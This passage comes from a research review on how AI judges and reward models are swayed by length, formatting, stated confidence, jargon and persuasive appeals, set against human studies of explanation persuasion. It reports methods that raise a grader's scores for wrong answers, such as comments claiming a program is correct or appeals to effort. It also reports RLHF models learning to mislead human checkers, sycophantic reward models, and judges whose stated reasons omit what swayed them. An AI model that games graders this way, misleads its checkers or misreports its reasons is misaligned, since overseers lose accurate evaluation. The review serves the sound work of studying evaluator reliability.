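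The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to think they understand how something works better than they do. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out how the devices work. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) found the same drop when they repeated a political version of the experiment, but not the more moderate opinions that earlier researchers had reported. Readers can therefore feel that an explanation makes sense without being able to reconstruct it, and trying to reconstruct it can show them that they can't. Commit-first judging similarly requires an AI judge to produce its own answer before it can approve someone else's.

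*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) tested whether a reason needs any content to persuade people. An experimenter asked people at a photocopier to let them go first, sometimes giving an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") and sometimes a real one (being in a rush).

| Size of request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
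| 5 pages | 60% agreed | 93% | 94% |
| 20 pages | 24% agreed | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked only when the request was small, and its effect may be weaker than that suggests. In a partial replication, Folkes (1985) found that people did respond to the reason's content when the request was small. Agreeing to a favour is also different from believing a claim. If the result carries over to AI judges at all, it should apply to those that give a quick verdict, like Tu and colleagues' judges, which had to reply in one word, and much less to those that reason first.

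### Irrelevant neuroscience

*The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) came closest to the kind of test needed for AI judges. The researchers wrote a good and a bad explanation for each of 18 psychological findings, and presented each explanation with and without an irrelevant remark about the brain. The good explanations gave a mechanism, while the bad ones only restated the finding.

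One of the findings is the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which just restates the finding. The added remark attributed the effect to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, which gives a location in the brain but doesn't explain why people make the mistake.

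The team asked 81 novices how satisfying they found the explanations, on a scale from −3 to +3.

| | Good explanation | Circular explanation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without neuroscience | 0.86 | −0.73 | 1.59 |
| With neuroscience | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.74 |

The irrelevant neuroscience barely changed ratings of good explanations, but it moved circular ones from clearly unsatisfying to slightly satisfying and cut the gap between good and bad by more than half. It also raised the ratings that 22 students in a neuroscience class gave to circular explanations. It did not raise the ratings that the 48 neuroscience experts gave to circular explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones.

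The versions with neuroscience were also longer, so length could have caused the effect. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated length from neuroscience by using a long and a short version of each kind of explanation. They padded the plain explanations with empty psychological wording and trimmed the neuroscience ones. The paper gives the number of participants as 381 in its methods section and 322 in its abstract.

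| Feature | Mean rating with it | Mean rating without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good instead of circular | 0.58 | −0.13 | 0.71 |
| Neuroscience added | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Long instead of short | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Greater length and added neuroscience each raised ratings about a third as much as replacing a circular explanation with a good one did, and the two effects were independent. If they add up, a long circular explanation with neuroscience would still score below a short good one without it. So people did respond to quality, but irrelevant features made up for much of the lack of it.

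In a second experiment, people compared a good explanation with a circular one and could also rate them as equal. They picked the good one 63.5% of the time when neither explanation mentioned the brain, 72.0% when both did, and 51.7% when only the circular one did. Random guessing would give 33%. Most of this effect came from the undergraduates. Among the online workers, adding neuroscience to only the circular explanation made no significant difference compared with leaving it out of both.

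A third experiment compared explanations that referred to brain scans in simple terms with ones that used technical terms, such as "fMRI" and "parietal lobe". People preferred both kinds to explanations without neuroscience, and the technical terms didn't increase the appeal. This counts against the idea that scientific-sounding vocabulary alone impresses people. The reference to the brain apparently appealed to them, even though it explained nothing.

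### A bonus for every explanation, or a mask for bad ones

These studies differ on whether irrelevant neuroscience makes people worse at telling good explanations from bad or more lenient towards both, a distinction that matters for AI judges. In the 2008 study, neuroscience mainly helped circular explanations by masking their faults. In later studies, it seems to give a fixed bonus to any explanation that mentions the brain, which is closer to leniency. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 385 college students, and in the first, irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of good and bad explanations alike. A fixed bonus also fits the side-by-side choices, because it cancels out when both explanations mention the brain and hurts judgment only when the circular one alone does.

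In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) collected 1,624 online ratings from 430 people, ranging from those without a high-school diploma to professors of neuroscience. They too found that adding neuroscience to an explanation raised its ratings among people with less expertise. They found no clear sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones.

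In their statistical model, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings from people with only a high-school diploma by about as much as replacing a circular explanation with a good one. It made almost no difference to ratings from people with a science degree, and it lowered ratings from trained neuroscientists. These estimates assume that the effect changes by the same amount from each level of expertise to the next.

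But expertise did not clearly make people better at telling good explanations from circular ones. Some neuroscientists with years of academic experience rated circular explanations two or three out of a maximum of three. Väth and colleagues suggest that experts can overestimate how well they understand their own field. They also cite a 2019 study by Hopkins and colleagues that is more favourable to experts, who gave good explanations an average of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66. Knowledge seems to help people resist a particular irrelevant remark more reliably than it helps them notice that an explanation is empty.

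The size of the effect varies a lot with the material. Väth and colleagues also tested the curse-of-knowledge item in class with 887 students between 2008 and 2022. These students liked the good explanation more without neuroscience, the opposite of the usual result, and this pattern became stable only after about 400 ratings. In the online study, ratings varied about as much between the 18 findings as between good and bad explanations. A test of an AI judge on a few questions could easily mislead in the same way. The overall effect is still well supported. A 2024 meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, covering 60 experiments and about 13,800 people, found a mild effect among laypeople.

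Evidence that brain images make research more persuasive is much weaker. McCabe and Castel (2008) reported that people found research more credible when a brain image accompanied the article, but the image could have been real evidence. One fictional article argued that watching television improves mathematical ability because watching television and doing mathematics activate the same part of the brain. The brain image showed that the active areas had the same shape and location, whereas the bar chart used for comparison showed only total activity. Replications by Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), with nearly 2,000 people, put the effect close to zero. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that images added nothing to the effect of neuroscience text.

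Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, describe an earlier experiment in which people rated explanations in several fields more highly when they included irrelevant language from a more basic science, such as chemistry in a biology explanation. Explaining something by its parts is often good science, so people may be applying a sensible rule where it doesn't hold. Weisberg and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the additions might have improved the explanations, although experts had judged that the additions explained nothing.

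### An equation that means nothing

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) avoided this doubt by adding an equation that could not have helped. Two hundred people with postgraduate degrees read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about job seekers with criminal records, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the abstracts, chosen at random, with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned anything that the equation's symbols could stand for.

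| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |
| All | 200 | 4.7 points |

The equation did not impress people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. Eriksson says the same of people with medical degrees, but that group had only 16 people, too few to support the conclusion. The equation's overall advantage was modest, at less than a quarter of a standard deviation.

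Having read more research did not protect people from the effect, which was at least as strong among those who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Knowledge of mathematics may protect readers because it lets them see that the equation has nothing to do with the text, but Eriksson points out that the experiment did not test this. An AI judge has read far more than any person, but on this evidence that should help it less than being able to work out what an equation means.

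### Liking an explanation and deciding well

Most of these experiments measure explanation satisfaction, which is how good an explanation feels to its reader. Researchers who study explanations of AI systems often measure it with a questionnaire from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). Users rate how much they agree with eight statements, such as that the explanation is satisfying, has enough detail and seems complete. The answers can show that a user feels well informed, but not whether the user understands the system or can tell when it is wrong.

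*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that people's trust in and preference for explanations did not predict how well they made decisions with them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people classified reviews and answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and their decisions were no better than when they saw only the AI's advice and stated confidence. In the terms used for AI judges, the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) both rose.

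Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of explanation length in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their 301 participants saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was correct. With the models' ordinary explanations, people barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUC between 0.59 and 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. The models' internal confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so the explanations left out much of the available information about which answers were likely to be correct.

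In the second experiment, the team varied the explanations' length and stated confidence. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. Stated confidence also had a strong effect. People trusted answers that began "I am sure" most, followed by "I am somewhat sure" and then "I am not sure".

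The long explanations contained more of the model's argument, so a reader who knew the subject might have found errors in them, but these participants mostly didn't know it. When they overruled the AI on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's own answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. The result is therefore most useful for predicting how a judge behaves when it can't solve the problem it is grading.

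Stated confidence can also help readers if it matches the model's internal confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues selected only the cases where it did, people were better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, since they still did not know the right answer when they doubted the AI's.

Research on people who read the traces of reasoning models is newer and has mostly addressed other questions. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked people which earlier step in a trace had influenced a later one, then compared their answers with what happened when the researchers removed or changed a step. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A trace can therefore seem coherent to readers who are wrong about which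 steps mattered. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, had 100 people rate several kinds of trace. People found DeepSeek-R1's traces the hardest to interpret, yet models trained on them performed best. Neither experiment measured whether seeing a trace makes people accept more wrong answers, which a comparison with AI judges would require.

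### How judges could acquire these tendencies

AI judges could learn human errors by imitation. A language model first learns to predict text, which includes many human verdicts on explanations, such as reviews, comments and marked homework. A model that predicts these verdicts well will reproduce some of their mistakes. It could also learn a misleading association without copying anyone's verdict. Published solutions are usually both correct and well laid out, so a model may treat a tidy layout as a sign of correctness. Wang and colleagues give this kind of explanation for fake reasoning bias. Such an association would resemble the one people make between ease and truth, which reflects a real correlation but misleads them when someone makes a false claim easy to follow.

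The second route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's choices between answers. If people prefer the longer or more confident of two answers they can't check, the reward model learns to give longer or more confident answers higher scores. Chat models trained this way often serve as judges.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found evidence of this in a preference model, another name for this kind of reward model. In 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. The researchers then tested the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on answers they had written to users who stated a misconception. It favoured a well-written answer that endorsed the misconception over a brief truthful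 correction 95% of the time.

That comparison slightly favors the false answer, because the brief correction gave no explanation and a reader might reasonably want one. When the truthful answer also explained why the user was wrong, the preference model usually chose it. But on the hardest misconceptions, it still chose the false answer about 45% of the time. Human raters, whose choices the model learned to predict, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

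Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with RLHF on questions about long passages and on programming problems, then had people check the answers within 3 to 10 minutes. Training made the answers more convincing but not more correct. People's false-positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on the passage questions and 18.3 on the programs. If people labeled such answers for the next reward model, its training data would include many wrong answers labeled as good.

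An explanation can evidently mislead by being hard to check as well as by being pleasant to read, which research on fluency alone would not have predicted. On the passage questions, the trained model selected or invented evidence and built consistent arguments for wrong answers. Its programs became harder to read, and they passed the simple tests that people tried.

Neither study traces a judge's error back to a particular human habit. A better test would compare the same model before and after preference training, on edits that change only the look of an answer. If the model already favours the more elaborate version before that training, the habit more likely comes from imitation, and if it does so only afterwards, the habit more likely comes from human preferences. Recent reasoning models are also trained on problems with mechanically checked answers, which does not reward appearance and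 may weaken habits from either source. Some faults of AI judges seem to have no human counterpart, such as marking a blank space as correct while looking at the reference answer.

### Predictions for AI judges

Research on people suggests that a surface feature should raise a judge's scores for both right and wrong answers. This would make the judge more lenient, which can also make it worse at telling the two apart.

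The expected strength of each effect depends on which people the judge resembles. In subject knowledge, a leading model is closer to Eriksson's mathematicians than to the novices in the 2008 study, so a meaningless equation should not raise its scores. But it may have been trained on the preferences of people who lacked that knowledge and had little time to check. If preferences are the main source of the problem, a judge could be able to identify a remark as irrelevant and still give credit for it.

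The table applies the findings to AI judges. Its last column shows whether the human evidence suggests that the effect should be weaker in more expert judges.

| Surface feature | Finding in people | Expected effect on a judge | Should expertise weaken it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | Repetition raises belief; strong colour contrast has little or no effect | Slightly higher scores for stock phrases and standard methods | Little, since knowing the facts does not stop the effect of repetition |
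| Signs of effort | Mixed results, sometimes reversed | Weak, and dependent on what the prompt suggests about effort | No; art experts were as susceptible as novices |
| Length | More satisfaction and confidence, no better discrimination | Higher scores for right and wrong answers | Probably, if the judge can check the extra text, but not tested |
| Irrelevant technical content | Higher ratings among people with less expertise | Higher scores outside the subjects the judge knows well | Yes; it may even lower scores |
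| Jargon in place of simple terms | No added effect | None beyond that of the content | Nothing to weaken |
| Meaningless equation | 4.7 points out of 100 on average | Higher scores from judges weak in mathematics | Yes, if the judge knows mathematics; wide reading is not enough |
| Stated certainty | Strong rise in confidence | Higher scores, most of all when the judge can't solve the problem | Probably, but not tested |
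| Reason without content | More agreement, but only to small requests | Higher scores from judges that give a quick verdict | Unknown; reasoning first should help more |

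## Which surface features raise an AI judge's score

The most direct way to test these predictions is to add one feature to answers whose correctness is known and measure how the judge's TPR and FPR change. Many studies instead ask a judge to choose between two equally good answers that differ in one feature, which reveals less about whether that feature can lead a judge to accept a wrong answer.

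### Length and formatting

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether making a program longer changes an AI judge's verdict on it. They collected beginner-level contest problems in five programming languages, with one right and one wrong human-written program for each. AI judges had to say whether each program was correct, without tests or a reference solution. The team then added unused functions, which lengthen a program without changing what it does. Adding eight made the Python programs five to six times as long. Gemini 2.0 Flash then accepted 89% of the right programs instead of 80%, and 53% of the wrong ones instead of 37%. The added length therefore made this judge more lenient, as expected from the human studies, but also worse at telling right programs from wrong ones, since the gap between the two acceptance rates fell from 43 points to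 36. Adding a single unused function had no consistent effect across judges.

As a judge, GPT-4o-mini seems to reward text that looks substantial rather than a high word count. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built answers to factual questions from true and false statements, and gave some answers extra clauses that sounded authoritative but added no content. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated answer in every pair with equal content, but penalized answers padded with obvious filler.

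Xu and colleagues then had 15 judges compare sets of 30 answers, two at a time, and checked whether the five answers with no false statements came out on top. Llama-3.1-8B ranked only half of these answers in the top five, and GPT-4o-mini ranked 56% there. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked all of them there, although Opus judged only one set. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found a similar trend for neutral padding, whose measured effect fell from 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B to about 0.13 for much stronger MiniMax models.

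However, capability does not explain all the differences between judges. Soumik (2026), whose paper has the same title as the 2024 *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on pairs of answers with the same content. In some pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. In others, one answer used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and the other was plain prose. The judges could declare a tie. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer minus the share in which it chose the other.

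| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 points | +40 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 | +76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 | +72 |
| GPT-4o | −4 | +10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 | +68 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest of the five judges, had one of the largest preferences for longer answers, while Claude slightly preferred shorter ones. All five still favored length when it was useful, choosing a complete answer over a truncated copy of it 88% to 100% of the time.

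On ordinary answers, the effect of length can almost disappear. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured it for 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, and none scored above 0.010. GPT-4o-mini, which always chose the elaborated answer in Xu and colleagues' test, had the highest score. The two measures differ, but the results probably diverge because elaboration sways judges when answers are nearly equal in quality and matters much less when one is clearly better.

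Comparing the mirrored sizes, markdown had a larger effect than length on four of Soumik's five judges, and the two effects were about equal for Llama. People seem to like markdown less than most of the judges do. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for every judge except GPT-4o. Asking the judges to reason in writing first reduced Claude's preference for markdown from 68 points to 49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 76 to 60. Jayarao and colleagues found a similar reduction for padding.

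Lists are different because people like them too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite answers so that two versions differed mainly in one feature. Models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and the reward models among them disagreed with the majority of human raters on only about 15% of these pairs. The reward models may have learned this preference from human annotators, who chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time in a sample of training pairs where only one answer had a list or similar structure.

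None of these formatting experiments used wrong answers or tested step labels alone. A judge that gives lists higher scores might also give a wrong solution a higher score for numbering its steps, but this is a guess.

### Stated confidence

People trust answers much more when they sound sure, and AI judges do the same when an answer states outright that it is correct. Moon and colleagues tested this by marking each program as correct in a short comment. The table gives the share of wrong Python programs that four judges accepted after this and other changes. The judges wrote out their reasoning before each verdict.

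| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% | 19% | 17% |
| Comment calling it correct | 49% | 48% | 35% | 42% |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | 45% | 48% | 31% | 18% |
| Comment crediting an expert | 39% | 40% | 19% | 17% |
| One unused function | 33% | 43% | 20% | 17% |
| Comment crediting a beginner | 29% | 32% | 13% | 15% |
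| Comments that misdescribe the task | 18% | 24% | 15% | 7% |

The comment claiming correctness mostly made the judges more lenient, as predicted. It raised the share of correct programs that Llama accepted from 49% to 83%. Llama had been rejecting so many correct programs that its discrimination improved, from 33 points to 41, while GPT-4o's fell from 48 to 43. Asking Gemini to write test cases before judging lowered its accuracy on unaltered programs from 72% to 67%, and the comment still raised its false positive rate by 7 points.

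Comments that misdescribed the task had the opposite effect, making every judge stricter and lowering GPT-4o's accuracy on correct programs by up to 27 points. These comments are not purely a surface feature, though, because a false description of what a program does might be a reason to doubt the program.

The effect of a confident tone depends on how the judge grades. For *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) wrote 5,120 short answers to factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and a mix of Hindi and English. Half were assertive, and half contained hedges such as "probably". GPT-4o-mini received a reference answer and graded each answer alone, then chose between pairs.

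When the judge graded single answers, its accuracy was 99.8% for both assertive and hedged ones. But when both answers in a pair were right, it chose the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases, although it could have declared a tie. Tone almost never outweighed correctness. The judge chose a wrong assertive answer over a right hedged one in only 2 of 1,280 cases.

Datta and Baitalik's 80-answer pilot had suggested a much worse bias. The judge accepted 95% of correct answers when they were worded assertively but only 60% when they were hedged. That gap disappeared once they fixed unnatural phrasing, mainly in Hindi, so a badly worded test can make a judge look biased when it isn't. The final result covers only one judge, on easy questions with the answer supplied. The human research predicts that the effect is strongest when the judge can't solve the problem, and this experiment could not test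 that case.

### Technical language

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, reward models chose the version with more jargon much more often than people did, and they disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half of the pairs that differed in jargon. The neuroscience experiments had suggested that jargon would have little effect on judges, because people in them did not prefer technical terms to simpler ones. The three language models that served as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed most from people on length and vagueness.

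Training may have amplified a small human preference for jargon. When only one of two answers in the training sample contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. Across the study's five features (length, structure, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness), having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choice but at −0.12 with people's choices. These tests measured preference, so they don't show whether jargon leads AI judges to accept wrong answers.

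The random variable names in Moon and colleagues' study fit the human research less well. They make a program harder to read, which should lower a reader's trust, but they raised the FPR of all four judges. Even names of two random letters raised Gemini's. Moon and colleagues suggest that such names look sophisticated. Judges may instead accept code when they can't follow it well enough to find the error. None of these studies added a meaningless equation, the feature about which the human research makes its most specific prediction.

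### Authority, effort and other appeals

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven kinds of persuasive appeal raise the scores AI judges give to wrong solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors in calculation, logic or notation for up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks. Fourteen judges, including GPT-4o and models from the Qwen and Llama families, scored each solution from 0 to 5 with and without an added appeal.

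The paper gives full results for four judges, or 24 combinations of judge and benchmark for each appeal. It reports average rises of 0.9% to 3.6%, but only across the combinations where the score went up. The table's last two columns include all 24.

| Appeal | Score rose, out of 24 | Average change, four judges | Average change, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the judge's supposed earlier verdicts | 22 | +3.2% | +1.7% |
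| To the writer's effort, which deserves fair treatment | 23 | +2.2% | +1.6% |
| To the judge's role as a logical grader | 20 | +1.8% | 0.0% |
| To an expert's approval | 18 | +1.5% | −1.0% |
| Flattery | 16 | +0.4% | −1.1% |
| To majority opinion | 11 | −0.7% | −4.5% |
| To hardship | 7 | −1.0% | −1.8% |

These effects are small, since a 3% rise on a score of 3.5 is about a tenth of a point. The scores without any appeal are more worrying. GPT-4o gave wrong solutions an average of 2.6 to 3.3 out of 5, and GPT-3.5 gave them 3.9 to 4.4. Some of those points may be fair partial credit for a solution with one mistake. Because the experiment included no correct solutions, it can't show whether the appeals made the judges worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

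Combining two appeals had a larger effect, raising the scores that Qwen2.5-14B gave by as much as 10.6% on one benchmark. Telling that judge to ignore persuasion helped against some appeals but not others. Having it write out its reasoning before scoring tended to increase the effect, because the judge repeated the appeal in its reasoning. Larger models were not reliably more resistant.

Claims of expert approval had little effect in the mathematics and code studies, but they did much more harm in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, which attached them to wrong options in ten-option exam questions. Average accuracy across five models fell by 14 points in mathematics, 16 in chemistry, 17 in history and 11 in psychology. In mathematics, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 started at 94% and lost only 3 points, while the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 lost 27. This fits the idea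 that a judge relies on authority when it is unsure of the answer. In history, however, a smaller reasoning model lost 32 points, more than any non-reasoning model.

On human preference data, the same kind of claim changed average accuracy by only −1 to +8 points. By contrast, *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that a range of biases had larger effects on preference data than on factual questions. A feature that has little effect on a judge in one kind of task may therefore still bias it in another.

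The evidence fits the prediction that effort has a weak effect on scores and that the effect depends on context. Mentioning effort raised scores slightly when combined with a request for fair treatment, but lowered them on average when combined with a mention of hardship and an admission that the solution might have flaws. Both appeals are poor tests of effort alone because of this added content. They also state the effort, whereas a long reasoning trace shows it, and no clean test separates the effect of showing effort from the effects of the trace's length and content.

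### Flawed answers that look the same

If judges failed only because of surface features, they should do well when a good and a flawed answer look alike. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with RewardHackBench, which contains 1,203 pairs designed to match in length, structure and formality. In 784 of the pairs, the good answer concerns law, policy or compliance. Two attorneys drafted or revised these answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to introduce a single flaw, and law students reviewed the results. The flawed versions average 1.01 times the length of the good ones. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, and the paper gives no length ratio for them.

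Eight reward models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Length and layout can't explain the errors, at least for the professional pairs. Some of the flaws still concern presentation, such as unsupported claims of authority, but others change the substance, such as leaving out a required step of legal reasoning.

In the professional pairs, the reward models did worst when the bad answer left out appropriate caveats. One model preferred the good answer in only 21% of those pairs and another in 40%, although the best reached 77%. This is partly a preference for confidence, but removing a caveat from legal advice also changes its content. All eight models have 20 billion parameters or fewer and score answers without reasoning first, so stronger judges might do much better.

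Liu and colleagues partly corrected the errors without retraining the model. A reward model of this type computes its score as a weighted sum of numbers in its last layer. The researchers found which patterns in those numbers distinguished good answers from the flawed ones the model had wrongly scored highly, then removed the weight on those patterns. The model then preferred the good answer 21 percentage points more often on the kinds of flaw they had targeted.

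### What judges report about their verdicts

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) found in *The Judge Who Never Admits* that reading a judge's explanation rarely helps a developer catch these errors. They showed six judges 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts, and asked for a brief reason with each verdict. They gave the answers invented labels, such as the year of writing or whether an expert wrote the answer, then swapped the labels.

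Dating one answer 2025 and the other 1950 shifted GPT-4o's choices on factual questions by 30 percentage points and Claude 3 Haiku's choices between creative texts by 71 points. Neither model mentioned the dates in its reasons. On the factual questions, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 46% and 57% of their reasons, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Judges also favoured answers labelled as an expert's, but almost never gave the label as a reason.

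A judge can fairly prefer one factual answer over another because of its date, since an explanation from 1950 may be obsolete, but this is much harder to justify for creative writing. The short format may also have left the judge little room to mention every influence. Either way, a judge's mentioning only content in its stated reason is poor evidence that nothing else affected its judgment.

Asking a judge for separate scores doesn't reliably isolate correctness either. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. Scores on most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93, so each added little information beyond the others. Good models may be better on every criterion, but the study had no independent measure of correctness to check this, so a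 judge's correctness score can't be assumed to exclude style.

The criteria also left 26% of the variation in the overall verdict unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it reasoned first, and about 90% when it did not.

Sometimes a judge's score is inaccurate because the judge has assessed too narrow a question. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studies explanations of why a rule system denied a request. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which disqualified it. An explanation that mentions only the assets is true, but a family that reduces its assets in response will be denied again. The study counts an explanation as valid only if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision.

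Three judges, including GPT-6 Luna, rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for the correctness of their reasons. These ratings barely separated valid explanations from invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.56 to 0.62 (guessing gives 0.5). That isn't necessarily an error, since most of the reasons were true. But the ratings also barely distinguished explanations that gave a real reason for the denial from those that didn't (0.54 to 0.56), which is much closer to what the judges had to rate. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUC of 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. The more capable judges could therefore identify flawed explanations, even though the correctness ratings barely reflected the flaws.

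### Correcting for length and style

Developers often try to remove a judge's preferences statistically. A common method models the chance that the judge prefers answer *a* to answer *b* as

P(*a* preferred) = σ(θ*a* − θ*b* + *c*(*x*a − *x*b) + κ)

Here θ is an answer's quality, *x* is a surface feature such as length, *c* is the judge's preference for that feature, and κ is its preference for whichever answer comes first. The function σ turns the total into a probability. After estimating *c*, the developer ranks answers by θ alone, as if they all had the same length.

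Xu and colleagues show that comparisons between answers can't determine *c* when each answer has its own quality and a fixed length. Suppose a judge treats every elaborated answer as two points better than a plain one. The answers may be equally good, with elaboration earning a two-point bonus, or the elaborated answers may really be two points better, with no bonus. Both explanations predict the same choices because, for any δ, adding δ*x* to each answer's quality and subtracting δ from *c* leaves the formula's result unchanged. In Xu and colleagues' tests, 26 times as many comparisons gave no more information about *c*.

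The length correction therefore depends on an assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated. If longer answers are better, the correction removes part of their quality as if it were bias. In simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and length exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

On real data, correcting an AI judge's scores for length has both helped and hurt. In one part of LLMBar, where the worse answers are designed to be attractive, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 40% of the time, while people chose it 13% of the time. A correction fitted with the human labels raised the judge's agreement with people from 58% to 86%. On SummEval, a set of summaries rated by people, longer summaries tended to be better, and a correction fitted without human labels lowered the share of the best summaries that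 the judge identified from 52% to 43%.

The proof applies when each item in the ranking has one fixed length. A leaderboard ranks models, whose answers vary in length from question to question, so its data provide some information about the judge's preference. But a model's longer answers may also be its better ones.

Xu and colleagues offer two ways around the problem. One is to write a short and a long version of each answer with the same content. Differences in quality then don't affect the judge's choice between them, so the choice directly measures its preference for length. The other is to collect some trusted verdicts and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the raw ranking does. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this check never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 trials at each sample size. But even with 40 comparisons, it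 approved only 59% of the helpful ones.

A developer can also make the answers equal in length before judging. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) did this for summaries of 200 articles. Asking for a word count wasn't enough, since the four models came within 10% of it in only 7% to 60% of first drafts. The team sent drafts back for revision until they fit, and the share of comparisons won by the longer summary fell from about 74% to 57%. This method avoids estimating the judge's preference, but it can still remove real quality if a model's strength is including more useful detail.

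## Whether graders of mathematical proofs accept wrong proofs that look complete

Proofs are probably the hardest test of whether an AI judge can tell correct reasoning from reasoning that only looks correct. Many problems ask only for a proof, so there is no final answer to check. One false step can invalidate everything that depends on it while the text still reads as an orderly argument. Even when a problem has a final answer, getting it right doesn't show that the proof is valid. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, found that only 59.5% of the answers by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, contained a valid proof. Yet o3 got about as many final answers right as Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score fell by only 8% when a valid proof was also required.

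Wrong proofs also rarely include a statement that the model could not solve the problem. Dekoninck and colleagues found one in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and o3 wrote all but five of those 114. A judge therefore nearly always receives a wrong proof that is presented as complete.

### Points, marking schemes and agreement

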